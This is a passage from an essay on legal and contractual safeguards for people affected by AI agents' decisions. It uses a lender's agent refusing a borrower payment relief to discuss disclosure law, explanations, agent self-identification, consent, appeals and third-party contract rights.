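2. The lender will ensure that the agent identifies itself as an AI agent acting for the lender whenever it communicates with the borrower, or with anyone else about her request.
3. Within five business days of a refusal, the lender will send the borrower a reference number, the main reasons, each figure the agent relied on with its source and date, the change that would have led to approval, and the contact details of a person who can correct mistakes.
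4. The provider will give the lender the log of any decision within two business days of a request.
5. The provider will give 30 days' notice before it changes the model or a data source, and will report any fault that may have affected decisions within 24 hours of discovering it.
6. Each week, the provider will send the credit manager a report of refusals and exceptions, and will disclose any payment or other interest that could influence which services the agent uses.

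Under the third term, the borrower might read that payroll data from 1 March listed her income as $4,200 a month, and that the agent would have approved her request if the figure had been below $3,400. If she now earns $2,900, she can see the mistake at once. The lender's staff can also use the date to look for the cause.

The lender needs a matching term with the verification company, because the provider may not know how old the payroll data is. Providers will probably ask for an exception to the fifth term for urgent security fixes. That seems reasonable if they give notice within a day of the fix.

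### The legal minimum

Statutes already require some disclosures, and a contract cannot reduce those requirements. The table gives the main rules as of early December 2026. "GDPR" is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

| Rule | What people must receive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Notice of solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, their logic and their likely consequences. It is due when the organisation collects the data from the person, or usually within a month if the data comes from elsewhere | Since May 2018 |
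| GDPR, Article 15 | The same information on request, normally within a month | Since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | An indication that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Notice that a high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work | From 2 December 2027 |
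| EU AI Act, Article 86 | On request, an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | In practice, from 2 December 2027 |
| California's automated-decision rules | Notice before use and, on request, an explanation of the logic and the outcome for that person | By 1 January 2027 for businesses already using such technology |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Notice of use and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a plain description of the decision and the technology's part in it | From 1 January 2027 |
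| Australia's Privacy Act | A statement in the organisation's privacy policy of the kinds of decisions its software makes and the kinds of personal information it uses | From 10 December 2026 |

The later European dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026 that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Article 86 depends on the same classification, so it is unlikely to help anyone before those duties start. The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness. An agent that decides whether to relax the terms of an existing loan may count as one, so a cautious lender would assume that it does.

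Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in one respect. The GDPR's specific duties to explain a decision's logic cover decisions that software makes on its own. Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. If an employee of the lender signed off every refusal, borrowers might lose the explanation under the GDPR but could still claim one under Article 86.

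Article 26 also requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only if the logs are under their control. A lender whose logs are on the provider's servers may therefore have little to keep, which is another reason for the fourth term. When a serious incident occurs, the deployer must inform the provider and then the authorities. The supply contract has to cover the reporting of less serious faults and what the provider must tell the deployer.

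California's rules may not help the borrower. The state's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, and that includes much of what a consumer lender holds. This exemption would not cover an employer that used an agent to screen job applicants. Federal credit law separately requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but a refusal to defer payments may not always count as a refusal of credit.

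Colorado's law replaced a broader AI act, passed in 2024, that never took effect. Australia's duty is the weakest in the table, because an organisation can satisfy it with a few paragraphs on its website. A borrower there would learn that her lender uses software for some decisions, but the new duty would not entitle her to be told why she was refused a loan.

The draft clause meets most of these requirements but needs some additions. In Europe, the first notice must also explain the likely consequences of the decision. In California, it would have to describe the consumer's rights to opt out and to obtain access.

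### What counts as an explanation

The leading European ruling on explanations, case C-203/22, concerned an Austrian phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too low. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her the algorithm would not, because most people could not follow it.

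The words "actually applied" matter because an explanation can be short and clear but still false. Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer information suggesting that her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

That is a particular danger with agents that run on language models. The lender could ask its agent why it refused the borrower and forward the answer, but IMDA's paper warned that a model's written reasoning may not record how it reached the decision. It is safer to report the data and rules that the agent used and then test the explanation. The lender could rerun the request 20 times with an income of $4,200 and 20 times with $3,300. If the agent refuses 19 of the first group and approves 19 of the second, the lender has good grounds to say that income made the difference. If the results barely differ, it should look for another reason.

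Companies often object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. The court held that in such cases the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. California, by contrast, lets a business leave trade secrets out of its notices. The confidentiality terms in a European lender's supply contract should allow it to explain decisions to borrowers and to give the provider's documents to an authority.

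### Must an agent identify itself?

Anyone dealing with software has to ask whether an agent is acting at all and, if so, for whom. When the representative is human, only the second question arises, because the other side can see that it is dealing with a person.

Under agency law, a human representative who conceals the principal they act for is personally bound by the contract. Riedl and Desai explain that disclosure also lets the third party check beforehand whether the principal can pay. Personal liability does not deter software, but they suggest that courts may one day hold developers liable for agents that hide whom they work for. They want developers to train agents to disclose this as part of being honest.

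For ordinary purchases, they think existing payment systems already do much of this, since a seller's software asks for an account or a card before it accepts an order. These systems don't cover dealings that come before payment or never involve it. For example, some bots book restaurant tables to resell them, and if a table goes unsold, it sits empty and the restaurant has nobody to charge.

Statutes mostly address disclosure that an AI is involved, and only where it is dealing with a human. Article 50 of the AI Act protects people who interact with an AI system. A California law in force since July 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Neither gives a website's owner a general right to know that an agent is browsing, which was the issue in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity.

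Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under a federal anti-hacking statute and its Californian counterpart, and obtained a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

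The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned that injunction on 4 August 2026. The federal statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court took "whoever" to mean a person and regarded the assistant as a tool. The user's browser exchanged data with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and sent back instructions, so the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the site. A court could decide differently if an agent contacted a website directly from its developer's servers. The Ninth Circuit said that it was not creating a new legal regime for agents.

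Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* describes Amazon's request for a rehearing. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. The case continues in the lower court, to which the judges had returned it, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

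Amazon has since turned to contract law. The August ruling did not affect its right to enforce its terms of service, and Ropes & Gray point to an earlier dispute in which such terms were enforced. LinkedIn failed to use the anti-hacking statute to stop a company called hiQ from collecting public data, but later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, from its store. Amazon objects, among other things, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Customers who send Muse to the store see a message that an unauthorised agent breaches the conditions they accepted.

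When a shopper logs in, Amazon already knows whom the agent is acting for, but it also wants to know that it is dealing with an agent. The restaurant may suspect that it is dealing with a bot but cannot tell whether the bot is acting for a real diner. A contract should therefore require two separate disclosures, that an agent is acting and for whom, as the second term of the draft clause does.

Current products are a poor guide to either. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents in their index disclose by default that they are AI. Seven agents had published stable identifiers that a website can check. Six used identifiers that resemble those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so websites could verify their origin. These figures describe documentation at the end of 2025, and some agents may disclose more than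 their developers have written down. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer, so the lender would probably have to configure it.

Disclosure can harm users, because a website that can recognise agents can block them, including agents that would have found the user a better price elsewhere. But it is hard to see how a seller could set fair terms for agents it cannot recognise. In the lender's case, disclosure is clearly right, because an employer that receives a request for someone's payroll records needs to know that an agent sent it, and on whose behalf, before it can check that the borrower gave permission.

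### Do organisations give the notices they owe?

New York City's Local Law 144 has required notices about hiring software since July 2023. It covers tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. The employer must have the tool independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

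For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for these disclosures at 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, fewer than 5% in each case. An employer largely decides for itself whether its tool falls under the law, and if it decides the tool does not, it has no duty to publish anything. An outsider cannot tell such an employer from one that is ignoring the law, so these figures do not show how many employers broke it.

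The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. Relying on complaints was never likely to work, because candidates who get no notice don't know they have anything to complain about.

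A contract can avoid both weaknesses. The lender could promise to keep proof of every notice it sends and, if it believes a use of the agent doesn't require a notice, to record why in writing. An auditor could then compare the number of notices with the number of decisions. If the agent decided 16,000 requests in a month and the lender sent 15,200 notices, the lender would have to account for the other 800.

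### Notices that people do not understand

People can receive a notice and learn nothing from it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped its privacy policy, and 98% missed terms requiring them to give up their first-born child in exchange for the service. Borrowers would probably also miss a paragraph about AI in the lender's loan terms, though it might satisfy a regulator.

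The borrower is far more likely to read two sentences on the screen where she asks for relief than a clause she accepted years earlier in her loan contract. The form of the notice also matters. Brown and Yamoah describe health chatbots in Ghana that assess symptoms by mobile phone and are sometimes a patient's first point of triage. They warn that the interface might give patients no sign that an AI system is assessing them. Patients there differ widely in language and in experience with digital services, so a written notice in English would miss many of them. A short spoken message in the patient's own language could reach more.

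More detail often makes a disclosure less useful. If the lender listed all 60 data fields that its agent read, the borrower might never notice the one that was wrong. The lender would do better to put the decisive figure first and offer the full record to anyone who asks for it, such as a debt adviser helping her.

The lender can also test whether borrowers understand its letters. It could ask 200 borrowers whose applications the agent rejected to read their letters and then say who made the decision, which figure mattered most and how to correct that figure. If only 120 answered all three questions correctly, the success rate would be 60%. The contract could require a rate of, say, 80%, and oblige the lender to rewrite any letter that falls short.

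## When can an affected person refuse, object or demand a human decision?

A borrower who learns that she was denied a payment break because of payroll data from 1 March knows what went wrong, but whether she can do anything about it depends on her rights and when she can use them.

An agent may need the affected person's consent before it can decide her request, or she may be able to opt out and have a human decide instead. She may also be able to object to a proposed refusal before it takes effect, or appeal afterwards. These routes differ most in what happens if she does nothing.

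| Route | Who must act | If nobody acts | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent beforehand | The organisation asks and the person agrees | The agent may not decide | Optional uses, where declining costs the person little |
| Opting out of automation | The person, before the decision | The agent decides | Routine decisions that a human could make about as quickly |
| Objecting while a decision is pending | The person, after notice of the proposed decision | The decision takes effect | Decisions that can wait but are hard to undo, such as ending a benefit |
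| Appeal | The person, after the decision | The decision stands | Urgent decisions, and those the organisation can reverse or compensate |

All four depend on notice, since nobody can opt out of an agent they don't know about. A contract can combine them. For example, the lender could put an opt-out on its request form, give three days' warning of a refusal and accept appeals for 30 days.

### How Article 22 works

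In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The lender's refusal probably qualifies, because no human saw the case and the borrower still owes $6,000 that she cannot pay. If a loan officer had genuinely considered her request, Article 22 would not apply.

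The article gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, which sounds like something they have to claim. But as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains, the EU's Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition in principle, which protects people whether or not they invoke it. The lender therefore needs an exception before its agent decides anything. TLT's *SCHUFA case*, a law firm's commentary, lists three:

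- The automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The contract exception is not enough for a decision based on sensitive data, such as information about health. If the borrower explains that she lost hours because of an illness, the lender would need her explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest, to base a decision on that fact.

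A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must provide safeguards that at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The borrower could therefore send her latest payslip and ask a member of staff to look again. The lender would normally have a month to respond, which is too long if her next payment is due in ten days, so the loan terms should set a shorter deadline.

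### How a company's own terms can open the way

Companies write most of their contracts with consumers, so the contract exception gives them some influence over the limits on their own conduct. Suppose the lender's loan terms promise a decision on every relief request within ten minutes. The lender could argue that it needs an agent to perform the contract, because no employee could work that fast. If that argument succeeded, a borrower who never consented to automation would lose the protection of the prohibition through a clause she probably didn't read.

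The word "necessary" is the main obstacle to this argument. In a 2023 case about Meta, which concerned a different but similarly worded article of the GDPR, the Court of Justice held that a company can justify using personal data as necessary for a contract only if the use is objectively indispensable to an integral part of that contract. If the lender's staff could answer requests within two days, the ten-minute promise looks more like a convenience than a necessity. However, Europe's data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift them, and a large lender could make a similar argument.

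### When a score counts as the decision

A company might also try to avoid Article 22 by having one business calculate a score and another make the decision. The Court of Justice considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A German bank had refused a woman a loan based on a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. According to TLT, SCHUFA argued that the bank, not the agency, was responsible for the decision.

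The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, gives two reasons. First, the German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Second, people would otherwise lose their protection. The bank made the final decision on the loan but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision, so the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation from either.

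Under the ruling, a bank that refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on the score, but it is uncertain whether a bank that refuses 600 after looking at other evidence does too. A term in the supply contract stating that the bank always makes the final decision would not settle the question, because the court looked at how the bank actually used the score.

A scoring company may also have trouble finding an exception. SCHUFA had no loan contract with the applicant, so it could not easily argue that its score was necessary for one. The verification company in the lender's case has the same problem if its income figure counts as a decision. Whether it counts is less clear, because the figure reports past earnings, while SCHUFA's score was a prediction. But if the lender's agent refuses nearly everyone whose reported income exceeds $3,400, the figure determines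 the outcome as firmly as SCHUFA's score did.

### Has European reform changed the rule?

Article 22 was still unchanged in early December 2026. The European Commission had proposed rewriting it in the data protection part of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI Act amendment already in force. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the proposal the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, and warned that automation could become the default for decisions about jobs and credit.

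The Council, which represents the member states, has been more cautious. Its first compromise appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). An April working paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), also kept the prohibition but proposed a looser reading of the contract exception. Under its recital 38, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

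Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but do not create rules. This one would still help the lender considerably. The strongest objection to the lender's ten-minute promise is that its staff could decide the requests themselves. Under the recital, that fact alone would no longer defeat the lender's case.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Talks will begin once the European Parliament has its own position, expected in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). At present, Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object when a company relies on its own legitimate interests or on a public task, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Council would also extend this right to all processing of personal data by AI, whatever the legal basis. If this change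 survives the negotiations, a borrower could object even where the lender relies on its contract with her.

### The United Kingdom and California

The United Kingdom has already loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a company can automate most significant decisions on the basis of its legitimate interests. It no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or covered by explicit consent. The company must tell the person about the decision and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data. These rules cover decisions made without "meaningful human involvement".

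A British borrower therefore depends mostly on review after the agent has decided. A German borrower has the same review rights, but her lender must first justify using an agent.

From January 2027, California's rules will let consumers opt out of a business's use of automated decision-making technology in their case. The rules cover areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and apply where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

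The opt-out has wide exceptions. A business need not offer it if people can appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. An employer also need not offer it for hiring decisions if it uses the technology solely to assess how well applicants would do the job, provided the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers allocating work and setting pay. The employer initially judges whether its own tool works. A job applicant could therefore have neither an opt-out nor an appeal under these rules, and the exemption for financial data may exclude the borrower too.

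### Can a borrower in arrears consent?

European law and many companies' terms still give consent an important role. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) sets out criteria for valid consent, which include that people have true and complete beliefs about what they are agreeing to, that they act without coercion, and that the party asking for consent has no power over them. The GDPR adds that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. For consent to a decision by an AI agent to be valid under these criteria, people must know what they are agreeing to, have a real alternative, be free from pressure and be able to withdraw.

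The consent of a borrower in arrears is likely to fail most of these tests. She may know that an agent will decide her request, but not that it approves 60% of requests like hers while the lender's staff approve 70%. The lender may offer a human decision instead, but if that takes three weeks and she pays a $35 late fee each week, refusing the agent costs her $105. The lender can also start default proceedings, so she has good reason to accept whatever it proposes. If she consents on Monday and the agent rejects her request on Tuesday, withdrawing consent on Wednesday does not undo the rejection, because withdrawal only affects what happens afterwards.

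Singh asks whether consent from a desperate person is right. In this case, the lender can remove much of the pressure by publishing the two approval rates and suspending fees and default proceedings for anyone who chooses a human decision. The borrower's consent would then mean much more, because the only drawback of declining would be a longer wait.

Job applicants who decline automated screening are harder to protect. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and five decline. If a recruiter reads those five applications after the agent has filled the interview list, the five have lost their chance by declining. The employer could consider all the applications on the same day and not tell the recruiter who declined, but applicants would have to trust it to do so. European regulators think that current or future employees are unlikely to give consent freely, because of the imbalance of power. An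 employer that wants to automate screening should therefore look for a legal basis other than consent.

### Objection and appeal in place of consent

A right to object or appeal avoids some of these problems. The borrower acts once she knows the proposed outcome and the figure behind it, so she doesn't have to guess in advance how well an agent will treat her. The organisation also cannot use a ticked box as evidence that she accepted whatever the agent might do. Singh criticises the usual practice of notice and choice partly because people accept any terms when the terms are complex and they cannot negotiate.

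Reviewing only contested cases also takes much less staff time. If the agent decides 16,000 loan requests a month and refuses 1,600, and a human needs 15 minutes for each review, reviewing every request would take 4,000 hours a month and reviewing every refusal would take 400. Reviewing only appeals would take 40 hours if one refused borrower in ten appealed.

Reviewing refusals only on request saves the lender time, but it leaves the borrower to make the appeal. Someone with debts, long shifts or poor English may be the least able to write one, even if her case is strong. Where refusals cause serious hardship, the lender should therefore send them to a human automatically. In this example, that would take an extra 360 hours a month, but no borrower would miss a human review because she didn't ask for it.

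An appeal that succeeds after two months may come too late for a family that lost its income in the meantime. The US Supreme Court recognised this in *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970), which requires a hearing before the state ends someone's welfare payments. A contract can similarly delay the effects of a proposed decision while an objection is open.

Under the GDPR, the borrower can ask for a narrower kind of pause. If she disputes the accuracy of the payroll figure, she can ask the lender to restrict its use until the lender has checked it. This might stop the lender from relying on the old figure, but it does not oblige the lender to grant relief. The contract should specify what happens in the meantime, for instance that the lender charges no late fees until it answers.

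Effective human oversight requires power to intervene, access to the relevant information, authority to act, and procedures for contesting and correcting decisions, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a workshop of 30 experts. The paper also notes that another company may hold the logs. If the verification company will not reveal where the wrong income figure came from, the lender's reviewer may be able to do little to correct it.

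### When several people have a stake

Singh suggests that, ideally, everyone an action might harm should consent to it. In Singh's example, an agent should ask everyone in a group photograph before posting it online. This works fairly well for photographs, because the agent can leave the picture unpublished if one friend refuses.

Many decisions have no such harmless fallback. If an agent gives one nurse Christmas Day off, another has to work. A borrower may want to defer payments on a joint loan while her former husband wants to pay it off to avoid further interest. If either can veto the agent's proposal, that person gets their way by default, or can demand something in return for agreeing.

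Vetoes also become unworkable as the number of people who hold them grows. Suppose 200 people compete for one job, and each independently has a 99% chance of accepting automated screening. The chance that all of them accept is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A single objection would stop the employer from using the agent for anyone, including candidates who prefer it because they expect a human to be biased.

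A better rule would let each person have their own case reconsidered without letting them block everyone else's. The reviewer should hear from anyone who would lose if the appeal succeeded, such as a nurse who would then have to work at Christmas. It will sometimes be too late to reverse the result. An employer that has already filled the job could offer a wrongly rejected applicant compensation or an interview for the next vacancy. A veto makes more sense when a decision concerns only one person and refusing it harms nobody else.

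### Agents that accept terms for their users

The borrower's own agent might fill in the relief form and tick "I agree to an automated decision". *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) argues that under European law consent always comes from a person, not the software, and that the usual limits on an agent's authority apply. The user can also still rely on mistake, fraud or duress. For instance, a faulty recommendation from the agent might lead to a mistake, and a deceptive interface might amount to fraud.

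American law is less settled. Frankfurt Kurnit consider it an open question whether consumers have received notice, or given informed consent, when only their agents dealt with a company's terms. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, consent has to be explicit, and a general instruction such as "sort out my loan" is probably not explicit enough. An agent that reads every clause could leave the borrower better informed, but it could not give her another lender or make her arrears less urgent.

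Agents also accept terms on behalf of companies. When the lender's agent calls the verification company's agent, it may agree to rules about how long the lender can keep payroll data. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a way to record which terms an agent accepted and whether it followed them. The idea came partly from building a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each user had accepted. Those records proved that users had accepted the terms, but not that they had understood or followed them. Half of the users spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen.

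Anumati, which is Sanskrit for consent, uses three linked records:

1. The service publishes a policy document, in which each clause is a permission, a prohibition or an obligation. The document has a version number and a digital fingerprint.
2. Before using the service, the calling agent creates a consent record. For every clause, it must state whether it understands the clause and whether it disputes it. It can accept some clauses and dispute others, in which case the service blocks the functions that the disputed clauses govern.
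3. Before each action, the agent creates an adherence event. This cites the relevant clause, records a decision to proceed, refuse or escalate, and gives a reason.

A new version of the policy or a change to the agent's model, tools or instructions requires fresh consent. Otherwise the software acting under the terms might differ from the software that accepted them. Validating a trail of 1,000 adherence events took about 0.27 milliseconds on a laptop, not counting network delays or signature verification.

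In a demonstration, a marketing agent accepted a policy that banned combining session data for behavioural profiling, then tried two calls to a data-analysis agent. Anumati blocked the call whose stated purpose was behavioural profiling and allowed the one whose stated purpose was statistical analysis. The marketing agent supplied these purposes itself, so the same check would have allowed profiling if the agent had described it as statistical analysis.

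Kadaboina claims that these records can prove compliance as well as agreement. That is too strong, because a consent record and an adherence event together show only that an agent accepted a rule and wrote down a reason for thinking an action complied with it. Kadaboina acknowledges that the agent reports its own understanding and that the design assumes good faith. To check whether the action complied, the verification company would need independent evidence, such as the lender's storage logs.

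The records could still be useful in a dispute. If the lender's agent recorded that it had to delete payroll data after one day, and the lender still had the data a month later, the lender could hardly claim that it had overlooked the rule. However, Anumati covers only terms between the two agents, so it does not record the borrower's agreement. She still has to give permission for the payroll lookup herself.

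### How often people appeal, and how often they win

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that cover many older Americans. These plans often require approval before they pay for treatment. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, insurers decided about 52.8 million approval requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

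People win appeals less often in other systems. KFF found that customers of plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered. These figures cover payment claims rather than advance approval, so the two systems are not directly comparable, but in both, most people do not appeal a denial.

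Insurers overturned roughly 380,000 of the about 470,000 Medicare Advantage denials that were appealed, but this doesn't mean that four in five of all denials were wrong. Nobody reviewed the 3.6 million denials that weren't appealed. If every reversal corrected an error, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all the unreviewed denials were right, to about 98%, if all of them were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which suggests a share well below 80%. Some reversals also reflect new evidence, such as a missing medical record, rather than an error in the original decision.

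KFF's data do not separate denials that software made or influenced from those that a human made alone, so they cannot show which are more accurate. The plaintiffs in a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth allege that an algorithm for predicting how much care patients need after leaving hospital has a 90% error rate, because about 90% of appealed denials are reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, successful appeals account for fewer than one denial in 500. That group is far too small and selective to measure the algorithm's accuracy. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

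Companies can get a better estimate of an agent's error rate by reviewing a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged. Suppose the lender's agent refuses 1,600 borrowers in a month, 80 appeal and 60 win, a success rate of 75%. The lender then has staff recheck 200 of the other 1,520 refusals, and they find that 30, or 15%, were wrong. That rate suggests about 228 wrong refusals among the 1,520. Adding the 60 successful appeals brings the total to about 288, so the agent was wrong in roughly 18% of its refusals, and most of the people it wrongly refused never appealed.

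## What can people enforce if they never signed the contract?

If the borrower's appeal fails and she goes to court, she needs to show that somebody broke a duty owed to her. The most useful promise may be in a contract she never signed. Suppose the provider promised the lender that the agent would never refuse relief based on payroll data more than 30 days old. The agent refused her relief based on older data, so the provider is in breach, but it made the promise to the lender.

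Under the doctrine of privity, a contract normally gives rights only to its parties, so the borrower cannot sue the provider for the breach. The lender can sue, but it may have lost nothing, and may even have gained from the late fees it charged her. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 4 in essence*, a textbook summary, reports the criticism that privity creates a legal "black hole" when the only party entitled to sue is not the one who suffered the loss.

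*Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a paper on software that helps clinicians make decisions, concludes that privity prevents a harmed patient from suing the developer for breach of its contract with the clinic. English courts have sometimes let a contracting party recover a third party's loss. The third party must have no claim of their own, and benefiting them must have been a shared intention or known object of the contract when the parties made it.

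### Rights written into the supply contract

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* lets an outsider enforce a contract term if the contract expressly says so, or if the term purports to benefit the outsider and nothing in the contract shows that the parties did not intend the outsider to enforce it. The contract must also identify the outsider by name, class or description, so "borrowers who request payment relief" would be enough. Commercial contracts often exclude the Act, which usually defeats a claim based on the second ground.

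The borrower would have the same remedies as a party, but she would also be subject to the contract's limits. CMS's *The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* mentions deadlines for claims, a requirement to try mediation first, and clauses that make each company liable only for its own share of a loss. The provider could also use against her certain defences it has against the lender. Unlike a party, she could not use the general rule that limits on liability for negligence must be reasonable.

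The Act does not let outsiders enforce an employment contract against an employee. The borrower therefore could not use the Act to sue the credit manager, even if her job description made her answerable for the agent.

American law distinguishes intended beneficiaries, who can sue, from people who merely happen to benefit. In *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected an employee's attempt to sue her employer's payroll company over unpaid wages. Constangy's *California Snapshot* sets out the three conditions she failed to meet:

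- The claimant would benefit from the contract.
- Providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties.
- Letting the claimant sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

Employees benefit when ADP runs the payroll properly, but the employer hired ADP for its own convenience. A court could say much the same about a lender that buys income verification to speed up its own decisions.

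The wording of a promise also matters. In *Doe I v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc* (2009), workers at foreign factories relied on a code of basic labour standards in Wal-Mart's supply contracts. Adams Drafting's *Wal-Mart Case Raises Issue of Categories of Contract Language* explains that they lost because Wal-Mart had never promised to monitor its suppliers' compliance. A term stating that the lender "may audit the agent for unfair refusals" would probably not help borrowers either. "The lender will audit the agent every month" is at least a promise, but borrowers would still have to show that the parties meant it to benefit them.

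### The borrower's own contract

The simplest way round privity is for the lender to make the promise itself, in the loan terms. If those terms ban refusals based on old payroll data, the borrower can sue the lender without proving what the provider promised or did. The lender can then try to recover its loss from the provider.

A statute may add terms that the lender left out. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, for example, every contract to supply a service to a consumer includes a term that the trader will use reasonable care and skill.

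This route doesn't help people without a contract, such as most job applicants. It also depends on terms the lender wrote. In the United States, those terms may require individual arbitration instead of a court case, and courts generally enforce such clauses.

### How the EU's data transfer clauses do it

European data protection law offers a working example of third-party rights. A company that sends personal data to a country that the EU has not found to protect data adequately normally needs other safeguards. In 2020, the European Commission described one of these, a set of standard clauses, as the most widely used transfer tool, according to Digitalisation World's *EU data protection rules empower citizens*. The current text is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021).

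Suppose the borrower lives in Germany and her employer sends her income data to a verification company in India, whose use of the data is outside the scope of the GDPR. Each company decides for itself why and how it uses the data, so they sign the module for that situation. It works as follows:

1. Under Clause 8.3, both companies must keep the data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. If either learns that data it sent or received is outdated, it must tell the other without undue delay.
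2. Under Clause 10(d), the verification company may not make a significant decision about her by automated means alone unless she explicitly consents or local law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Even then, she can obtain human review.
3. Clause 3 lets her enforce both of these duties, although she signed nothing. The exceptions are mostly terms that concern only the two companies or the regulator.
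4. Under Clause 12, a company that breaches her rights must compensate her. If both are responsible, she can recover the whole amount from either.
5. Clause 18 lets her sue in Germany, where she lives.

If her employer reported the cut in her hours and the verification company kept using the old figure, she could sue that company in a German court.

The companies cannot bargain these rights away. They may add protections, but if they alter the clauses, they lose the legal basis for the transfer. The clauses also override any conflicting agreement between the companies. By contrast, Taylor Wessing's *The EU Data Act SCCs* notes that companies can modify or ignore the standard clauses for the EU's Data Act.

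The modules for processors, which handle data on another company's behalf, require a processor that hires a sub-processor to give people equivalent third-party rights in the sub-processor's contract. A similar rule for AI agents would require the lender's provider to include borrowers' rights in its contracts with suppliers.

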